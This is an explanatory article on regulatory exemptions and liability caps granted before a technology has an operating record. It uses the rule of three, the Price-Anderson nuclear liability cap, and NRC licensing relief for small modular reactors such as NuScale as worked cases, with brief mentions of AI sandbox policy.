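# Regulatory Exemptions and Safe Harbors Granted Before a Technology Has an Operating Record

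## What an exemption is, and what an operating record can show

A regulatory exemption is permission not to follow a rule that would otherwise apply. Legislatures and agencies often grant exemptions, usually because an old rule fits a new situation badly. They have granted some for technologies that hardly anyone had used yet, often while also limiting what injured people could recover in court. In 1957, when civilian nuclear power had barely begun, the US Congress capped what the nuclear industry would have to pay for an accident. Commercial spaceflight, drones, driverless cars and financial technology each received some relief in later decades, and lawmakers are now considering it for artificial intelligence (AI).

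None of these technologies had much of an operating record at the time. An operating record is data on performance and harms in real use, together with the amount of use, or exposure, such as miles driven, flights, or prescriptions. A company that reports no accidents but doesn't disclose how many miles its cars drove has no operating record in this sense. Judging a harm rate also requires a baseline, which is the existing practice to compare it with, such as human driving.

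Whether early relief is worth granting depends on what the government gives up and whether use of the technology then produces evidence that anyone can learn from.

### Forms of relief

Six forms turn up again and again.

| Form | What it removes | What it normally leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption (a waiver, if someone applied for it) | The duty to follow a particular rule | Other rules, and lawsuits over harm |
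| Safe harbor | Liability or penalties, for those who meet stated conditions | Full liability for those who miss the conditions |
| Liability cap | Payment for an accident above a fixed sum | Safety rules, and payment up to the cap |
| Moratorium | A regulator's power to make certain rules for a set period | Rules already on the books, and lawsuits |
| Regulatory sandbox | Whatever the program's terms relax, for selected firms and a limited time | Supervision, and often liability |
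| No-action letter | Most of the risk that one agency will enforce a rule against a described activity | The rule itself, and lawsuits by private parties |

Agencies use "waiver" and "exemption" loosely. In *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, used "waiver" for relief that Congress has expressly permitted and "exemption" for relief that it has permitted by implication. ACUS also advised agencies to consider granting relief to applicants who show that their own conduct will achieve the rule's purpose, which is hard to show for a technology with no operating record.

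Unlike the other forms of exemption, a moratorium takes a power away from government and leaves firms' existing duties unchanged. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is similar. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one example, a June 2026 AI draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte.

A no-action letter is the weakest of the six. According to *No Action Letters*, a guide from the SEC, the US securities regulator, a firm describes what it plans to do, and the staff may reply that they would not recommend enforcement on those facts. The staff can change their minds later.

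Sandboxes are harder to define because the label covers programs with very different terms. The OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes can facilitate experimentation in artificial intelligence* lists their common features as a temporary waiver or other flexibility, a trial-and-error approach, and close contact between firms and regulators. Most descend from a British program for financial firms in the mid-2010s. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) quotes the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which defines an AI sandbox as a "controlled framework" in which providers develop and test a system "for a limited time under regulatory supervision". That definition does not mention waivers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act. Utah's sandbox can offer a firm much more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* lists exemptions from state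 law, capped fines and "cure periods", which give a firm time to fix a violation before it pays a penalty. A Utah waiver does not protect a firm under California or federal law.

Throughout the table, the labels matter less than whether the relief frees a firm from following a rule or from paying for harm. A safety rule applies before anyone gets hurt, by requiring a test, a license or a design feature. Liability makes the firm pay after the harm, and it encourages care only because the firm can foresee that cost.

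Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act treats fines and liability separately. A firm in a sandbox remains liable for any damage its experiment does to third parties, but authorities may not fine it for infringing the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith. A liability cap works the opposite way. The rules and inspections still apply, but the firm knows that losses above a certain amount will fall on someone else.

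The separation is less clean in practice. A startup with two million dollars in assets and no insurance has, in effect, a liability cap of about two million dollars, whatever the statute provides. An exemption can also weaken an injured person's lawsuit, because they can no longer point to a broken rule.

### The timing problem

Discussions of whether to grant relief before the evidence is in usually start from a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In its early stages a technology is still easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Later, when the harms are plain and people have built factories, careers and habits around the technology, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

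Both sides of the exemption debate can use the Collingridge dilemma. Supporters of early relief can argue that rules written now, in ignorance of a technology's effects, will aim at the wrong harms, while opponents can argue that an industry that grows up without rules will become entrenched and fight them later. The dilemma alone does not settle which danger is worse. Adam Thierer, a leading advocate of "permissionless innovation" (roughly, letting people try new technologies without asking first), describes the dilemma in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) as the difficulty of getting genies back into bottles.

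Collingridge proposed ways to control technology despite the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open, making decisions easy to correct, and managing entrenchment early. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. Applied to exemptions, his advice favors relief that a government can revoke.

The dilemma also doesn't apply equally to every technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a new technology can carry an old and well-understood risk. A new engine still emits pollutants whose effects chemists know, so a regulator does not need ten years of operating data to set a limit. The article also counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes on the whole, because engineers built in layers of backup and a small number of competent organizations ran the systems.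 It finds the most trouble where the cause of harm is new, the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities.

A technology with no operating record lacks one kind of evidence, but other kinds may exist. The next question is how much an operating record could prove.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 100 times and no patient has died. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons in this position, many of whom were claiming zero deaths in the early boom of endoscopic surgery. They pointed out that an operation with no deaths so far can still have a death rate above zero, and that a simple formula gives the upper limit of that rate.

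The formula takes a few lines to derive. Let *p* be the true chance of a death in one operation, and assume that each operation is independent and carries the same chance. The probability of getting through *n* operations with no death is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

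*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. With no events in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*, a good approximation once *n* passes 30. For the surgeon, 100 operations without a death cannot exclude a death rate of 3%, but the same record is also consistent with a rate of one in a million.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, a US policy research organization, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Its baseline was American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse requires *n* miles without a death, where 3/*n* = 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

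For comparison, Google's test fleet drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, the absence of deaths over that distance could not rule out a death rate of about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Commercial fleets have since driven much farther, but this was the kind of record legislators had in 2016.

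A distance of 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. At the human rate, a fleet would average three deaths over that distance. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average one and a half and have only about a 22% chance of finishing with none, so most fleets that safe would fail the test. A single death raises the required distance to roughly 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also asked harder questions than whether cars are "no worse than humans". To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, a fleet must drive about 8.8 billion miles, and a safer fleet would need more because its failures would be rarer. Showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, takes about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the hundred-car fleet. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

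Injuries and crashes are much easier to count than deaths. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the distances needed to show a 20% improvement fall to 161 million and 65 million miles, respectively. A large commercial fleet can drive that far. But using injuries to estimate deaths assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as human drivers, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

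The human baseline is also a problem, because it changes over time and omits many crashes. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that was safer than human drivers in one decade might be less safe than those in the next. Kalra and Paddock cite one estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported. A company that reports every minor collision will therefore look worse than it should when compared with human drivers.

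### Why rare disasters are different

With cars, a handful of deaths is enough to show a bad death rate, so a regulator can act before the total gets large. This is much harder with some technologies that do their worst harm all at once, because that harm can occur before the operating record shows the risk.

If the public would accept one catastrophic accident per 10,000 years of operation from a hypothetical type of plant, operators would need 30,000 plant-years without a catastrophe to demonstrate that rate from clean operation alone. A hundred plants would take 300 years. After ten years, they would have accumulated 1,000 plant-years, and by the rule of three, the upper bound on the accident rate would be 3 in 1,000 per plant per year. If the worst accident would kill 10,000 people, ten years without a catastrophe could not rule out an average toll of 30 deaths per plant per year, which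 nobody would call safe.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that most people inside such systems, and even most of the institutions, will never experience a severe accident and so cannot learn from one, though they can learn from smaller failures. Such learning works best with stable, standardized designs, since a major redesign changes how things can go wrong.

The formula assumes that every trial is alike and independent. A driverless fleet that installs new software halfway through its 275 million miles has, strictly speaking, two shorter records. Cars that share software can also fail together. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new source of crashes, and a fleet's earlier miles would not reveal the risk of an attack that hits every car at once.

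A count of zero is also only as reliable as the search behind it. When a medical study reports that "no serious adverse effects were seen", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. A six-week trial of 3,000 people can put an upper limit on the risk of an allergic reaction, but not on the risk of a cancer that takes ten years to appear. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators' guidance relies on the rule, but that the rule can also make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

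Because of that overstatement, some statisticians dislike stopping at the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends a Bayesian approach, which starts with a "prior", an explicit statement of what people already believe about the rate, and updates it with the data. Supposedly neutral priors do not solve the problem. After *n* clean trials, two standard ones give average rates of about 1/*n* and 1/(2*n*), so the choice of prior alone can double the estimate. The paper's principle is that "it is better to be candid than conservative", so it recommends putting real knowledge into the prior instead.

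Before a technology has an operating record, knowledge about it has to come from engineering analysis, simulation, component tests and experience with similar machines. Kalra and Paddock recommend much the same methods but concede that uncertainty will remain even after all of them are used. A government therefore acts on incomplete knowledge whether it grants relief or refuses it.

### The arguments as predictions

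People usually argue for or against early relief in general terms, but each argument implies predictions about what will happen after a government grants relief. The historical cases can test those predictions.

The arithmetic above supplies the main argument for relief, which is that an operating record requires exposure, and exposure comes only from use. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, add that looking only at safety on the day of introduction can hide important things, and that policymakers may have to weigh small short-term risks that lead to larger long-term gains. Waiting also harms people if the existing practice is dangerous. If this argument is right, use should grow under relief, somebody should count the harms, and regulators should revise the rules in light of the count. Relief that increases use without producing a usable count fails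 by this standard. Kalra and Paddock wanted this process built in from the start, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers.

*More late lessons from early warnings*, a Nuffield Council on Bioethics commentary on European Environment Agency studies of past technologies, gives a reason for skepticism. It argues that critical decisions come when nobody can see more than a couple of steps ahead, and that they are often only partly reversible. On that view, the data may arrive too late to use.

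Supporters also argue that uncertainty deters investment. A firm that cannot tell which rules apply, or what a lawsuit might cost, may never build the product. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls for light-touch AI rules that deal with core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Marcelin reports some evidence for the investment claim from finance, where studies suggest that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment. If the claim is right, money and firms should arrive after relief is granted, and faster than in comparable places without it. The comparison is essential because an industry promising enough to win relief from a legislature may well attract investors anyway.

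Opponents of early exemptions first object to who bears the risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a common pattern in which an innovation's benefits are immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and spread across the public. Early exemptions can widen this imbalance. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* criticizes a current US bill on AI sandboxes as an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". If such critics are right about risk, victims or taxpayers should end up covering accident losses that the firm would otherwise have paid or prevented.

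A second worry is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. If it occurs, firms with relief should have more accidents, or spend less on safety, than similar firms without it. The effect should be stronger for liability caps than for exemptions that still allow lawsuits. This is the hardest of the predictions to check, because a firm with capped liability may still take care to protect its reputation or its own expensive equipment.

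Critics also expect temporary relief to become permanent as people build around the exemption, which is Collingridge's entrenchment again. Many relief laws have a sunset, a date on which they end unless lawmakers renew them, and critics predict that lawmakers will keep renewing them. Renewal alone proves little, though. ACUS advises agencies that grant many similar waivers to consider changing the underlying rule, and a government that makes relief permanent because of a good record has done what the supporters promised. The critics are right when lawmakers extend relief with no better evidence than they had when they first granted it.

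## The 1957 cap on liability for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act, which capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, became law on September 2, 1957, three months before the first full-scale American nuclear power plant started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Congress passed the Act for a ten-year term and has since renewed it five times, most recently until 2065.

### Why Congress acted before the plants ran

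A 1954 law had let private companies own reactors, but a lack of insurance held them back. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, explains that insurers had no claims history to price from, few reactors to spread the risk over, and little premium income, yet could face a single ruinous loss. By combining their capacity, they could offer about $60 million of cover.

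Power companies and equipment suppliers, including General Electric, told Congress they would probably stay out of the nuclear business without a limit on liability. They had an obvious reason to say this, since they were asking for protection. The insurers' refusal to cover more than $60 million is harder to dismiss, because it meant turning away premiums. Both houses passed the bill that summer with little controversy, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*.

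The owner of a large reactor had to buy the full $60 million of private insurance. If an accident did more damage than that, the federal government would pay up to another $500 million, a promise known as an indemnity. Nobody owed anything beyond the combined $560 million, which is about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. The protection also covered the firms that designed, built and supplied the plant. Safety rules and licensing stayed in place.

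The ten-year term limited only the government's authority to indemnify new reactors, and a reactor that already had an indemnity kept it for as long as it operated.

Congress had an official estimate of the damage an accident might cause. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740 after its report number. The commission's staff assumed a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, calculated how far radioactive material would spread, and estimated that the worst accident would cause up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. They judged such an accident extremely unlikely but had no operating record from which to calculate the odds.

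The Act would have covered $560 million of the $7 billion in estimated property damage, or 8%. Private insurance alone would have covered less than 1%. Unless Congress voted them more money, victims would have borne the other $6.4 billion, a figure that excludes deaths and injuries. The cap was the sum of what insurers would sell and what Congress was willing to add, and was clearly not based on the damage estimate.

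### Renewals and the move to pooled payments

| Renewed in | New expiry | Most that each large reactor's owner pays into the pool | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1977 | No pool yet | Keep firms in the industry while replacing federal money with private cover as insurers offered more |
| 1975 | 1987 | $5 million | Move the cost from the government to reactor owners |
| 1988 | 2002 | $63 million | Make more money available to victims |
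| 2005 | 2025 | $95.8 million | Keep cover available for new reactors and adjust payments for inflation |
| 2024 | 2065 | $158 million (2025 figure) | Continue cover for new reactors |

Congress also made claims easier to prove. Since 1966, people harmed by a serious release of radiation have had to show only their loss, its amount and its cause, not that anyone was at fault.

The 1975 renewal required all owners of reactors of at least 100 megawatts of electric capacity to share any damage above the private cover, paying up to $5 million per reactor after an accident. Because the total limit stayed at $560 million, each new reactor reduced the government's share. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the owners' payments could total $400 million. Private insurance by then supplied the other $160 million, so the federal indemnity for large reactors had in effect disappeared.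 Some proposals to limit the liability of AI developers copy this arrangement.

The renewals changed the terms of the 1957 law, and by 1988 Congress also had better evidence about the risk of accidents. The first large federal study of accident probabilities, published in 1975, put the chance of a core meltdown at 0.005% per reactor per year. By 1985 the NRC had raised its estimate to 0.03%. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also happened before the 1988 renewal, which raised the limit to about $7 billion.

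The 2024 renewal better fits the critics' prediction of entrenchment. Arceneaux and colleagues' draft had recommended extending the Act by ten years so that Congress could consider larger changes as advanced reactors developed. Congress instead extended it by 40 years in a spending law.

The expiry dates never put much pressure on the industry either, because a sunset of this kind can stop the government from granting new relief but cannot withdraw relief already granted. The authority to cover new reactors ran out on August 1, 1987, and Congress did not restore it until August 20, 1988, but existing plants kept their protection throughout. *Senate Report 109-99*, written before the 2005 renewal, likewise described a lapse as a problem for new reactors.

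### The challenge in court

People living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued to overturn the cap. A federal district court agreed that the cap violated their Fifth Amendment rights to due process and equal protection. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

The justices treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which needs only a rational purpose, and accepted that encouraging private nuclear power was such a purpose. They also thought victims got a fair exchange for losing the right to sue without limit: an assured fund, relief from proving fault, and Congress's promise, added in 1975, to review any accident whose damage exceeded the cap and take whatever action it thought necessary. The promise does not commit Congress to a particular sum.

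To have standing to sue, the residents had to show that the cap was harming them. They argued that Duke would probably not finish the plants without it, which was also the industry's argument for the cap. The district court accepted their argument, and the Supreme Court let the finding stand. The title of *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act* (1978) suggests that some lawyers thought the justices had stretched the rules on standing to reach the main question.

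### What the fund has paid, and what it could pay

In March 1979, nine months after the ruling, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, some of whom later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

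The total cost was about $71 million, with $42 million spent on claims and $29 million on expenses. That was roughly half the private insurance then in force, so neither the other reactor owners nor the government had to contribute. No American nuclear accident since 1957 has exhausted this first layer of insurance.

The fund is now much larger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the owners of 95 reactors are liable for up to $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge on the owners' payments can raise it to $16.3 billion. Victims might have to wait for the money, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate, full payment would take more than six years.

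For license renewals, plant owners have estimated the off-site economic cost of their most severe projected accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues found that these estimates range from $6 billion to $56.8 billion. Today's fund would cover all of the lowest estimate and about 29% of the highest. The coverage available in 1957 would have paid for 8% of the WASH-740 worst case.

In the Fukushima disaster of 2011, three Japanese reactors released radiation. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports of over $90 billion in damage to the public, while Arceneaux and colleagues give a total above $200 billion. The American liability limit for a similar three-reactor accident would be $47.8 billion.

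Reactors below 100 megawatts still operate under the 1957 figures. They do not join the pool, and total liability for an accident at one remains capped at $560 million, a limit that has lost about nine-tenths of its original value to inflation. In a plant designed by NuScale, one insurance policy of at most $74 million would cover all six 77-megawatt reactors, and the federal government would pay damages above that amount, up to the cap. The federal indemnity therefore still covers some of the newest designs, which have the least operating record and for which the government is now also relaxing licensing.

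### Whether the cap brought in investment

Eighty large reactors had licenses by 1982, and 110 units were operating in 1996. Supporters of the Act credit it with making this possible, and the companies' testimony in 1957, 1965, 1985 and 2005 consistently supports that view. But the claim is hard to test because the United States has no uncapped nuclear industry for comparison.

Japan's 1961 compensation law sets no ceiling on what a nuclear operator owes after an accident, yet Japanese utilities built more than 50 reactors. The law does, however, shield suppliers from liability and allow the state to help an operator that cannot pay, as happened after Fukushima. Investors there may have cared less about a formal cap than about knowing that the government would help an operator that could not pay.

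Lenders still worry about liability even with the American cap in place. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Japanese lenders feared having to pay for an accident at small reactors planned in Tennessee and Alabama (*US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal*, reposted by nuclear-news, 2026). US officials had told the lenders they would not be liable but had not put that assurance in a legal document.

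### The size of the subsidy

Economists treat the cap as an implicit subsidy and value it at the premium operators would have to pay to insure damage above the cap. Nobody sells such insurance, so economists have to infer the premium.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the probability of accidents of every size. They used the premium that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They assumed that losses follow a log-logistic distribution, which allows for rare, very large losses. They then calculated the subsidy from the expected damage above the cap.

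Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that the earlier calculation had misread the insurance contract. Let *f*(*q*) be the yearly probability density of an accident that does *q* million dollars of damage. An insurer that covers the first $160 million of any accident should expect to pay, in millions of dollars per year,

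∫₁¹⁶⁰ *q* *f*(*q*) d*q* + 160 × ∫₁₆₀^∞ *f*(*q*) d*q* = 0.28

The first term covers accidents that the policy pays for in full. The second covers the $160 million that the insurer pays toward each larger accident. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that the policy paid nothing toward those larger accidents, so they attributed the whole premium to smaller ones. As a result, they overestimated how often accidents happen and inflated their estimate of the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

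The Congressional Budget Office, in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), estimated an even smaller effect, with full liability adding less than 1% to the cost of power from a new plant.

| Estimate | Liability limit at the time | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | $21 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million |
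| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | Over $10 billion | About $0.6 million |

Most of the spread comes from the corrected reading of the contract and the rise in the cap, which leaves less damage uncovered. Larger estimates still circulate. A fact sheet from NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, cites a federal estimate of $3.05 billion a year for the whole industry in 1991 dollars, or about $28 million for each of roughly 110 reactors.

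All of these estimates depend on a probability that nobody has observed. In *Capping Environmental Liability*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied the same method to a Canadian reactor using ten different expert views of the worst case, and got subsidies ranging from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year.

The calculation for the United States used the NRC's figure of 8 in 10 million per reactor per year for an accident costing $10 billion or more. From 1982 to 2025, roughly 80 or more large reactors ran for a total of at least 3,400 reactor-years without such an accident. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,100 per reactor per year, which is roughly a thousand times the NRC's figure. Confirming the NRC's figure from accident-free operation alone would take 3.75 million reactor-years, or about 40,000 years for today's fleet.

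Economists also disagree about what would happen without the Act. The estimates in the table assume that operators would otherwise pay for all the damage. Rothwell later argued, in a passage quoted in Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, that there had been no direct subsidy. Companies in other hazardous businesses buy what insurance they can and go bankrupt if the damage exceeds their assets. The pool may give victims more money than this ordinary liability would. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the comparison with ordinary liability better describes what an injured person could collect.

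### Did the cap weaken care?

The theory of moral hazard predicts that the cap gave operators less reason to prevent accidents. Heyes and Liston-Heyes add that an operator also has less reason to keep an accident from getting worse, because its liability stops rising once the damage passes the cap. Pooling weakens the incentive further, because the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same share per reactor as every other owner. For a company with one of 95 reactors, that share is about 1% of the second layer.

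In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) modeled how much the cap might matter. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered plants to install better control-room displays, emergency procedures and response centers, but set no common deadline. Dubin and Rothwell calculated when a profit-maximizing utility would comply, assuming that the new systems would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%.

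In the model, the average plant would wait 3.81 years to install the safety systems if the pooled payment were $5 million, and 3.58 years if it were $65 million. If installing the systems also reduced the $65 million payment by 30%, the wait would fall to 1.65 years. These estimates are not observations of what utilities did, but they suggest that a much higher cap does little for safety if careful and careless owners pay the same. Congress has kept the payments equal. Premiums for the private layer varied with a plant's safety performance, but only from 20% below the standard rate to 30% above it.

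Defenders of the Act reply that utilities have strong reasons besides lawsuits to prevent accidents. The Supreme Court made this argument in the Duke Power case, noting that the cap did not change the licensing process and that a utility would suffer heavily if it lost its own plant. Three Mile Island soon supported the second point. The cleanup cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers spent on the public's claims and the litigation. The owner also had to borrow to buy replacement power, and state regulators stopped it from earning a return on the idle plant. For an accident of that size, a higher liability cap would have given the owner very little additional reason to be careful.

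The accident at Three Mile Island happened at a licensed and inspected plant, so it is evidence against relying on licensing and inspection to prevent accidents. Until 1975, the federal agency that inspected reactors was also responsible for promoting them.

Once every reactor owner had to help pay for accidents at other owners' plants, each had a reason to worry about the worst-run plant. Yet the companies did not set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect and grade members' plants, until after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The companies probably acted more out of fear of another accident, and of the regulation that would follow, than out of concern about a possible bill of $5 million per reactor.

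Researchers cannot use American data to separate the cap's effect on safety from that of federal licensing, because every commercial reactor in the country has operated under both. The argument that the cap weakens care is strongest for accidents whose damages would exceed the fund, and no American reactor has had one. A bankrupt owner would not pay the excess even without the cap, so preventing such accidents has to depend mainly on regulators and on the owner's wish to keep its plant.

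Congress took a similar view of the contractors that run the government's nuclear sites. The Department of Energy covers their entire liability. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that this indemnity supports safe practice. The law still lets the department fine contractors for safety violations, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowing and willful violations.

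## Licensing relief for small reactors not yet built

A small modular reactor (SMR) produces up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, less than a third of a typical large reactor's output. Its maker plans to build most of it in a factory and ship it to the site in pieces. Microreactors are even smaller. As of December 2026, no American plant sells power from either kind.

The 1957 liability cap also covers these reactors, but it did not change the safety rules. SMR developers have asked for relief from those rules, and since 2019 Congress, the NRC and President Trump have all taken steps to grant it.

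### Rules written for large plants

The NRC wrote most of its licensing rules for large light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. Developers of small reactors objected mainly to four requirements.

| Subject | What the rules required of a large plant | What small-reactor developers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | Plans to shelter or evacuate people within 10 miles | A zone that ends at or near the plant fence |
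| Control-room staffing | Four licensed operators on shift for a single running reactor | One small crew for many reactors |
| Security | At least ten armed responders on site at all times | A force sized to the harm an attack could do |
| Environmental review | A full environmental impact statement | A shorter review |

The case for licensing relief starts with the heat a reactor keeps producing after it shuts down, as the radioactive material in its fuel decays. At first this heat is 6% or 7% of full power. In a large reactor that is about 200 megawatts, and pumps have to carry it away or the fuel melts. In a reactor a twentieth of the size it is about 10 megawatts, which a pool of water can absorb without pumps. A small core also holds less radioactive material that could escape.

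None of this is controversial for a single reactor, but developers often plan to put several on one site, where an earthquake or fire could damage more than one.

Licensing relief could greatly shrink the emergency zone around a reactor. X-energy, an American developer, coats each particle of its fuel in layers that hold in radioactive material at very high temperatures. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), the company expects this fuel to allow a zone with a 400-meter radius. The standard zone, with a 10-mile radius, covers about 1,600 times as much land.

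### How NuScale used calculated risk

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, applied to the NRC at the end of 2016 for approval of a 50-megawatt reactor. Up to twelve reactors would sit in a shared pool of water, each inside its own steel containment vessel. In January 2023 the NRC certified the design, its first certification of a small modular reactor.

Nobody had ever run a NuScale reactor, so the company had to calculate how often one would fail. The standard method is probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each happens. For each event they then work out which combinations of equipment failures would let the core overheat. If *f*ᵢ is the yearly frequency of starting event *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the safety systems then fail to protect the core, the frequency of core damage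 is

*F* = Σ *f*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ

The individual numbers for a reactor with no operating record come from component tests and from decades of experience with similar valves, pipes and pumps in other plants.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years and two backup valves each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If the valves fail independently, the expected frequency of core damage from this cause is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in 100 million per year. If a shared manufacturing flaw also makes both valves fail together once in 10,000 attempts, that flaw alone leads to core damage at a rate of one in a million per year, a hundred times higher. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends heavily on how well analysts guess the rate of shared failures, and the records of individual parts provide little information about that rate.

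NuScale calculated that internal failures would damage the core of a running reactor about three times in 10 billion years. The NRC's usual benchmark is once in 10,000 years. By the rule of three, confirming NuScale's figure from accident-free operation would take 10 billion reactor-years. But even if the estimate were 10,000 times too low, the design would meet the benchmark.

The NRC considered each of the old rules separately rather than waiving them based on that figure alone. Three decisions illustrate its reasoning.

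Large plants need highly reliable backup electricity, usually from diesel generators, to run their cooling pumps. In NuScale's design, the safety valves move to their safe positions when power fails, and water then circulates by natural convection. The NRC exempted the design from the requirement for safety-grade electrical power. NuScale had tested the cooling on an electrically heated, one-third-scale model at Oregon State University.

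The NRC expects a reactor to stay shut down even if its most effective control rod sticks. NuScale's reactor might not, because a weak chain reaction could restart as the reactor cooled. The NRC granted an exemption on the grounds that the restart would not damage the fuel and that the failures needed to cause it were not expected to occur together during a reactor's life.

The NRC's staffing rule did not cover a control room with more than two reactors. At the single-reactor rate, twelve reactors would have needed 48 licensed operators on each shift. NuScale tested crews on simulated accidents, and the NRC accepted six operators for all twelve reactors, then three in 2021.

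Experiments supported the first and third decisions. The second relied more on calculation, whose weakness is that analysts can only add up the accidents they have thought of. Although the calculated risk was three in 10 billion, the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety raised a related problem in March 2020, more than three years into the review. NuScale's reactor uses boron dissolved in the cooling water to restrain the chain reaction. During a long emergency cooldown, water would boil off the core and condense elsewhere without its boron. If that diluted water flowed back into the core, power could surge. NuScale added holes to an internal structure so that the water would mix.

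When the NRC certified the design, it left three questions open, including whether the steam generator tubes could withstand unstable flow. Any company that wanted to build the plant would have to answer them. The relief was therefore narrow, and much of the reasoning behind it was public.

Relief on the emergency zone came later and depends even more on calculation. Under a rule the NRC adopted in 2023, the zone covers the area where a person could receive more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly what an American gets from natural sources in three years, in the 96 hours after a release. The calculation includes the likelihood of each accident, so a low enough probability can shrink the zone. This is awkward because emergency plans exist partly in case the calculations are wrong.

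### From exemptions to a new rule

Requesting exemptions one at a time is slow, and developers wanted rules that fit their designs. In the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, Congress required the NRC to write a licensing framework for any reactor technology by the end of 2027.

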